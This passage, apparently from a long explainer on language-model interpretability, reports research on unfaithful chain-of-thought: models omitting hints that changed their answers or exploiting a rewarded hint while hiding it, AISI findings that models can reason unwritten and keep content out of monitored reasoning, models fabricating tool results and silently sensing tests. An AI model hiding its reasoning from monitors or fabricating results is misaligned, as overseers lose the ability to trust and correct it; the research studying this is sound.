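They evaluated over 600 SAEs, mostly for models with under 3 billion parameters. For the most dominant quarter of features, the judge put the three passages in the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs and in further tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference.

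To measure redundancy, Zhang and Wang counted two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

Some near-duplicates arise through *sharding*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features that are active in different contexts. In one SAE, a feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations, both made the same token more likely, by similar amounts. An SAE might also have one feature for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour elsewhere. An explanation that names the first would suggest that gender mattered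 when only colour did.

But dominance only measures how active a feature is, and a very active feature may have little effect on a particular answer. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but only interventions like the California swap could establish that. Their results are a good reason to check the most active features before relying on them.

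### Choosing the level of detail

SAE features have the advantage that nobody has to list the concepts in advance. If a husky classifier had a feature for snow, researchers could find it without having thought to look for it. But when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, methods that learn from labelled examples usually do better, according to studies that Zhang and Wang review. It therefore seems sensible to use SAEs to find candidate concepts and other methods to test them.

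However, the features are not a fixed list of the model's concepts. In one of the studies that Zhang and Wang review, SAEs trained on the same data but with different random starting values shared only about 30% of their features. Another study found that features often split into smaller features, and that larger SAEs contain concepts that smaller SAEs lack.

Researchers choose the number of features before training. An SAE with fewer features than concepts has to omit some concepts or combine several in one feature, while an SAE with more has unused or duplicate features. Zhang and Wang call the right number $n_{\text{ideal}}$, but no one knows it for a real model, and it depends on what counts as one concept.

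Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't determine how to divide concepts into variables either. Tense and sentiment can be two variables with two values each, or one variable with four values, such as "past and positive". Both versions describe the same texts with the same probabilities, and the theorem applies to both.

For the tenant, "normal wear" is the right level of detail, because that category determines who pays under the lease. A developer whose chatbot gives good advice about floors but bad advice about carpets needs separate concepts for floors and carpets.

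## Can a language model put the explanation into words?

The tenant could ask the chatbot why it said "No". It would reply that scuffs are normal wear and that the lease exempts tenants from paying for it. This explanation is easier to read than a list of scores or features, and it has the level of detail that a tenant needs. But the model writes the explanation by predicting likely tokens, so the reason it gives may be plausible but may not be what led to its answer.

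### Reasoning before the answer

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, is part of the generated prefix, so it can influence the answer. Models get more questions right when they write out the steps.

A model's written reasoning is not necessarily an accurate account of how it reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In those cases the answer cannot have depended on the missing or altered steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. On one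 problem, it correctly worked out that the answer was 24 and then repeatedly answered 48.

Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's reasoning mentions a known influence on its answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If a model switches to the hinted option when given the hint, the hint probably changed its answer, so the reasoning ought to mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief.

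The researchers also trained a model in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in all settings except one. These experiments show that written reasoning often leaves out a decisive influence, but not that the steps it includes have no effect on the answer. On a hard problem, the model may need those steps to reach the answer.

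### How much a model can leave unwritten

Researchers can measure how hard a problem has to be before a model needs written steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gives models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. None of the earlier models tested got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. AISI's paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

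The 40 minutes measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and a model that is free to write may leave much less unwritten. Still, the tenant's question would take a lawyer only a minute or two, so a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra may not need its written reasoning at all for questions of that kind.

AISI also told models to keep particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they rarely managed it throughout reasoning that was tens of thousands of words long. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

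In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of this trend. They found that models reason better without written steps if their base model, the version that exists before any chat training, has a lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

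A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity because models that predict text better are generally more capable. Lowering it also improves the reasoning that models do without writing it down, whether or not anyone wants that.

Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*. Such a model sends its activations through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before writing a token.

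Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, but they expect readers to learn less from it as models become more intelligent.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's output. They and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case because training had compressed it, and the reasoning became more revealing in all three. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without explaining it. If the chatbot's reasoning were only "I'll tell them no", the tenant could predict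 the answer and still not know the reason for it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) accordingly treats the link from a model's computation to its written reasoning and the link from that reasoning to an outside reader as having separate limits.

### Justifications after the answer

If the tenant asks "Why?" after reading the answer, the model has already written "No", so its explanation cannot have influenced that answer. The explanation may still be true, because the model processes the whole conversation again and may well identify the clause that mattered. In the tests of MExGen, DeepSeek-V3's own ranking of the parts of an article did almost as well as rankings based on deleting parts.

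Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two weaknesses of such follow-up questions. The model rereads everything, so it can combine clues that it had not combined when it wrote the answer. For example, the chatbot might cite the lease clause, although its "No" came from what tenants' advice sites usually say about scuffs. The method also relies on the model to report honestly.

People's justifications can go wrong in a similar way. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Later work found that such reports draw partly on real traces of the decision and partly on misleading feedback. The researchers could tell which reasons were wrong only because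 they had recorded the original choice separately.

### Turning activations into sentences

A language model's activations are a separate record of this kind, but they consist of thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) in May 2026. It turns an activation into a few short passages of English. These passages need no labels, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder.

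Nobody knows the correct description of any activation, so researchers have no right answers to train on. Anthropic, in its public announcement of the method, explains how they get around this: a second copy of Claude works backwards from the description to the activation, and a description counts as good if the copy gets close. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under study reads a text, and the researchers take its activation $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
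2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the same model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation stands in this prompt where the embedding of a word would normally stand. The verbalizer writes a description $z$.
3. The *reconstructor*, another copy that ends at the layer $h$ came from, reads $z$ and nothing else. A learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$.
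4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the original.

In symbols, the two copies together minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\bigl\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The average runs over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each activation.

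The reconstructor learns by regression, with small changes to its weights that bring its estimate closer to the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because it affects the result only through its choice of words, and a choice between words has no gradient. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

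Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This is a share of the variation in the numbers, and it does not mean that 60 to 80% of the description is true.

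### Keeping the text readable

The training objective does not require English. Since both copies are powerful models, they could develop a private code that no person could read, or the verbalizer could copy out the input to the model under study.

To avoid the first problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with supervised training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages cut off at a random point and summarize the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even while the reconstructions improved.

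A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned at the start. In simplified form, its training maximizes

$$-\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2-\beta\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_{v}p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p_t$ contains the verbalizer's current probabilities for token $t$ of the description, $q_t$ contains the probabilities it would have given after the supervised start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the verbalizer gave "rabbit" and "mouse" a probability of 0.5 each after the supervised start and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is then about 0.37. If it instead gives 0.9 to a meaningless string that had a probability of 0.0001, the divergence is about 8. The penalty is therefore small when the verbalizer changes its choice between ordinary words, but large when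 it switches to gibberish.

To check for a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them or translated them into French before the reconstructor read them. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the descriptions' meaning. However, the writing deteriorated as training went on. In the supervised start to training, the verbalizer also learned its way of describing activations from one model's guesses about what another would be "thinking", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

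### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Earlier research at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

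They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original description $z$ and the edited one $z'$ into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's real activation at the line break:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z')-\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

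When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. That replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers already knew which layer held the plan.

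The success might have a simpler explanation, since adding something related to "mouse" to a model might make it write "mouse" regardless of any plan. A second experiment makes this less likely. Claude had to name a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in these descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit had not changed the words "odd" or "even". However, this behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

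### Faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model wrote in it.

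NLA descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is their most convincing case because the prediction was about something outside the model that they could check directly. But they don't report how many other leads from NLA descriptions they failed to confirm.

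In another case, a user asked Claude to do a calculation with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram that revealed the Texas step between Dallas and Austin, showed the same thing.

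### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements were more often true when they concerned the text's general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses to test in other ways.

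These checks compare statements with the text, so they don't show how often statements about the model's processing are false. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among their concerns, along with the fact that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of a description.

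### Does a good reconstruction mean a good explanation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective is flawed because it rewards descriptions that help reconstruct an activation, whether or not they are true. They imagine a description with two parts. One part states where the activation occurs, namely at apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the other states that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The first part only helps to identify the activation, while the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, the score would stay the same if the second were deleted or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, even if the explanation is false.

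Šekrst and Geld apply this to the Dallas experiment. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They admit that the example is idealized, because a real activation encodes more than Texas and the two phrases would not lead to identical reconstructions.

The NLA data also support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more than deleting unrelated false ones. A measure of truth would treat both kinds of false claim alike, so this one evidently rewards closeness to the subject, and true claims tend to be closest. If training had pushed the descriptions toward truth, the proportion of false claims should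 also have fallen, but it stayed about the same throughout.

The objection is right about the objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely concede it. They write that nothing in the objective forces a description to be related in meaning to the activation. They answer the objection with evidence from outside the objective, namely the altered rhyme, the training examples and the attribution graph. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that every case study has such support, and that the NLA paper does not treat a good reconstruction as proof.

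The cases still in dispute are those that nobody can check directly. An important one is whether a model suspects it is being tested when it hasn't written so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the NLA's descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed it in writing. To check the descriptions indirectly, they tried to strengthen or weaken the suspicion by comparing tests with real use, pushing the activations toward or away from a direction for "this is a test", and rewriting test questions to look more natural. The NLA's measurements mostly changed as expected, although some of the differences for rewritten questions were within the noise.

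Šekrst and Geld answer that these results show only that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. That state might be a belief about being tested, or it might be a response to a prompt that looks artificial or has the format of an exam. They raise the same doubt about the experiment with "penalized", where the edit may have changed what the model believed about its reward or may have worked like an extra line in the instructions.

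A developer who wants to know whether artificial-looking prompts change a model's behaviour can use the result whether the model is reacting to exam formats or reasoning about its situation. The difference matters to someone who wants to predict how the model would behave in a very realistic test, because a model that reasons about its situation might detect the test, while one that reacts to exam formats would not.

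Šekrst and Geld propose keeping the two parts of a description in separate fields and marking any untested claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis. They would also publish how often an NLA's checkable claims are false and assume the rate is at least as high for claims nobody can check. To test a claim about what an activation does, they would use the rabbit method, which involves editing the claim, reconstructing both versions and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. If the edit does not change the reconstruction at all, the score never supported that claim.

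### Tests with known answers

Individual cases cannot show how often an NLA's descriptions are useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Their first test is about *latent knowledge*, things a model has picked up from a text but cannot state when asked. Qwen had to name the writer's age group from blog posts, the period from prose written between 1700 and 1920, and the writer's native language from English essays by speakers of nine languages. They removed texts that gave the answer away. They tried 32 ways of asking, and for nearly all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

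So the descriptions brought out information that Qwen represented but could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions. For a model like that, researchers would need to find other things that it represents but can't report.

The second test uses misleading hints. Qwen was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, and then one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing kept cases in which Qwen answered the last question wrongly. They counted it as misled by the hint if it answered correctly without the mark, and as simply mistaken if it gave the same wrong answer without the mark. They asked each question five times with the mark and five times without it, and dropped those without a consistent answer in each version, which left 438 cases of each kind. A language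 model then had to tell the two kinds apart from the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar test, but their question was only whether the marks pointed to right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text. The question in the new version is what Qwen would have answered without the hint.

The third test looks for fabrication. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake. Only about 1% of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers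 did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

### What the changes improved

Bazzani and Mossing also used simpler tests to find out what an NLA misses. In one, versions of Qwen had learned to keep a secret word, and the description should reveal it. In another, the researchers added the direction for a concept to Qwen's activations at an early layer and checked whether the description mentioned it. They tried four changes to the NLA:

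| Change | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | The verbalizer reads activations from 28 layers instead of one | It finds more of the secret words and concepts that appear in early layers |
| Earlier tokens | The verbalizer also reads a weighted combination of the activations at all earlier tokens | It is better at dating old prose |
| Reward for accuracy | In a short final phase, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalizes false ones | More of its claims about the text are true, but it notices fewer added concepts |
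| Averages | The verbalizer also trains on activations averaged over up to 256 tokens | It copes better with long stretches of text |

An NLA with the first three changes did better than the original on most of the tests, but not on the ones about misleading hints or the age of blog authors.

The researchers applied the accuracy reward only briefly because applying it for longer made the descriptions vague. For example, one test text was about a Korean language programme that gives Cornell gift cards as prizes. The original NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA that received the reward throughout its training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which is true but vague.

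Averaging makes it practical to cover long transcripts. An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely the information is spread. Descriptions revealed the secret word mainly at the start of Qwen's reply, so averaging over 64 tokens, which gave that position a weight of 1/64, made the word harder to find. Signs of fabrication were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the window grew longer than the passage.

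### Why longer training hurt some scores

All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 of the 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept improving at revealing secret words and added concepts for most of the training. But they got worse at dating old prose and at naming a technique Qwen might plausibly have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps, even though the reconstructions were still improving.

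Bazzani and Mossing think this happened because the objective stopped rewarding the information. Descriptions in their experiments are limited to 150 tokens, so if a quotation from the text helps the reconstructor more than a remark about the style of the 1820s, training will gradually replace the remark with the quotation.

In another of their experiments, an NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original version. They then trained a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA. A reconstructor can therefore get most of a good score without any interpretation, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem yet, because the 12-token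 NLA did about as well as the original on most of their tests.

The scores for misleading hints and blog authors' ages stayed flat, possibly because the activations lack the information. Even Claude Opus 4.8 was much less successful at judging a blogger's age from the text than at judging period or native language. The hint test requires predicting what Qwen would have answered under another prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting the effects of prompt edits. An activation records what the model computed for the prompt it received. An NLA might find "normal wear" in the chatbot's activation just before it wrote "No", but the tenant would still not know whether the chatbot would have answered differently without the lease clause.

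## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

Suppose the tenant collects three explanations of the chatbot's "No". An attribution gives most of the credit to the word "scuffed". The chatbot cites the lease clause. A description of its activations mentions advice websites for tenants. Nobody can check these explanations against the true reason, because that is what they are meant to find.

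Researchers also disagree about what a correct explanation should describe. Suppose a model estimates people's weight from a scale reading and the weight of the coat they are wearing. The coat's weight is unrelated to the person's, but the model has to subtract it from the reading. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists proofs that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give suppressors some importance, and treats this as a fault. But the model uses the coat's weight, so a score above zero is correct for anyone who wants to know how the model works. The score is misleading only if a reader infers from it that people in heavier coats tend to weigh less.

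### Deleting the important parts first

A *deletion test* removes parts of the input one step at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each step. If the high-scoring parts are the ones that matter, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts with the parts missing and restores them in the same order, and in that case the output should rise quickly.

Suppose that, besides the question, the tenant's prompt contains the lease clause, a sentence about the floor's age and a greeting. If an explanation ranks them in that order, deleting them one by one might take the probability of "No" from 0.70 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.28, an average of 0.31. The opposite ranking might give 0.69, 0.62 and 0.28, an average of 0.53, so the first ranking does better.

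For generated text, the test also has to match the question that the explanation answers. Nguyen's rule is to delete only parts that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the method explained. If the explanation is about a whole answer, the tester should compute the probability of the original answer after each deletion, because generating a new answer each time would test a different claim.

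The test's main weakness is that the effect of removing a word is ambiguous. If the output changes because the remaining text is ungrammatical, the ranking looks better than it is. The choice of blank can even decide which method scores best, as it did in Enguehard's tests. The test also favors methods that compute their scores by deleting words. Completeness can't show whether an explanation is right either, since Nguyen found only a weak link between it and success on deletion tests.

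### Tasks with known answers

Another approach is to build the right answer into the task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted an instruction in a document and checked whether ContextCite found it. The test can be stricter in logic, because a program can work out the right answer for every possible input.

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random formulae that combine true-or-false variables with operators such as AND and OR, ten for each number of variables from three to ten. For each formula, they trained a small neural network until it gave the right result every time. Each network had 12 inputs, so at least two were always irrelevant. They then explained the network's output for every possible setting of the inputs.

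One benchmark judges explanations by the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of actual causality. In "False OR False", changing either variable makes the result true, so each has responsibility 1. In "True OR True", one variable has to change before changing the other affects the result, so each has responsibility 1/2. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone would change the result, so neither variable in "True OR True" counted as relevant.

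To compare a method's scores with the true responsibilities, they used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of scores, each rescaled to sum to 1. The result is 0 if they are identical. If the true scores are split evenly between two variables and a method gives the whole score to one of them, the result is about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

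The table shows the average divergence for formulae with ten variables. B-ReX is a version of ReX that the researchers wrote for this kind of data, and Saliency scores each input by its gradient.

| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values | 0.206 | 0.303 |

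XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, shows why Shapley values did so badly. If a missing variable counts as false, the first variable added to "True XOR True" raises the output from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the second lowers it back to 0. Each variable's Shapley value is its average effect over both orders, which is 0, although changing either variable would reverse the result. The Shapley value of "good" in "not good" was misleading for the same reason.

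B-ReX had the lowest divergence at every formula size. But it is designed to estimate responsibility, which the benchmark also uses as the ground truth. If the benchmark had used Shapley values instead, a different method would have won. B-ReX also lost one comparison on a different measure, how often the top-scoring variables are exactly the relevant ones. For a formula that joins two XORs with AND, it succeeded 64% of the time, while Saliency succeeded 77% of the time.

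Tasks with known answers require someone to define the correct explanation first, and success on a small artificial problem may not carry over to a chatbot. The benchmark is still useful for finding failures. For example, a method that gives zero to both variables in "True XOR True" cannot be trusted to show which inputs would change an output.

### Many explanations of the same network

Knowing the formula also isn't enough to tell how the network computes it. The network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are true, or by checking separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. Both procedures give the right result for every input.

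In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether existing tests for explanations of a network's internal workings would single out one procedure. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that produce the right output when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logical operations that always matched the neurons' values. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

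They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out each step. To test a match, they changed the result of a step in the procedure, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that both gave the same output. Swapping Texas for California in Claude was an intervention of this kind. Both procedures passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the neurons.

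As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler circuits did not narrow these to one explanation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations.

A task with two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so we should expect many explanations to fit. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has far more neurons in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in large models needs to show why. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

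One response is to accept several explanations as long as each makes correct predictions and lets people control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where two formulations of mechanics posit different entities but predict the same motions. Another response is to require more, for example that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out. The first response is enough for a developer who only wants to know what will change Claude's answer, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model really worked out the state before it named the capital.

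Retraining a model can cause a related problem. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as a person's age and year of birth. One trained model may rely on age and an equally accurate one on year of birth. A faithful explanation must then rank age higher for the first model and year of birth higher for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves from this that no ranking can be faithful, stay the same across equally good models and rank every pair of inputs. One particular model can still be explained, but the ranking may change after an update even if the model's answers don't.

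### Predicting what a change would do

An explanation should help people predict what the model will do in other cases, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. If the chatbot said "No" because of the lease clause, removing the clause should often change the answer. If the chatbot relied on what advice websites say about scuffs, removing the clause should make little difference. A tester can run the prompt without the clause to see which prediction is right.

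Such tests are possible only when someone can run the changed prompt, and then nobody needs the explanation to find out what would happen. Whether an explanation passes also depends on who makes the prediction. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of prompt changes but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident details that were often wrong.

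Many attributions also have a mathematical limit on what anyone can predict from them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *linear* if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others', each feature's score for that model is the sum of its scores for the other two.

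A loan model that uses only income shows the idea. An applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is £20,000. Two models agree at both points but differ in between and beyond:

| Income | Approval score, model A | Approval score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| £27,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £33,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Income is the only feature, so by completeness it must score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both models. The applicant would do better with £3,000 more under model A but not under model B, yet the explanations are identical. Anyone who reads the score and predicts that the extra money would help with probability $p$ is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1, so on average across the two models the reader does no better than someone tossing a coin.

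SHAP uses an average over other applicants instead of a single baseline, but model B can be adjusted elsewhere so that the averages agree too. With more features, the same argument applies to each feature's part of a sum because of linearity. The argument otherwise requires only that the models be flexible enough to include such pairs, and neural networks easily are.

Explanations of text have the same gap, although a word cannot increase slightly as an income can. If "scuffed" is the only input, a complete method must report the difference between the model's outputs for "scuffed" and for a blank. We cannot tell from that difference what the model would do with "stained".

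The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do on real models. It doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as plain gradients, which are not complete, but those methods may also fail. A simpler way to learn what £3,000 more would do is to run the model with an income of £33,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution. For a chatbot, that means running each prompt many times.

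### Do activations help with the prediction?

The theorem is about scores for inputs, so methods that read a model's activations might do better. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using prompt edits that their system, CHIVE, had already tried on real conversations. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation with Gemma 3 and a claim that a certain edit would change how often Gemma behaved in a certain way. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true. They checked its estimates for 1,294 such claims against CHIVE's measurements.

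In one version of the test, the predictor had only the conversation. In the others, it could also consult a tool up to five times. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, an NLA, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Two other predictors took the same test. The score is how often a predictor rated a true claim as more probable than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

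| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
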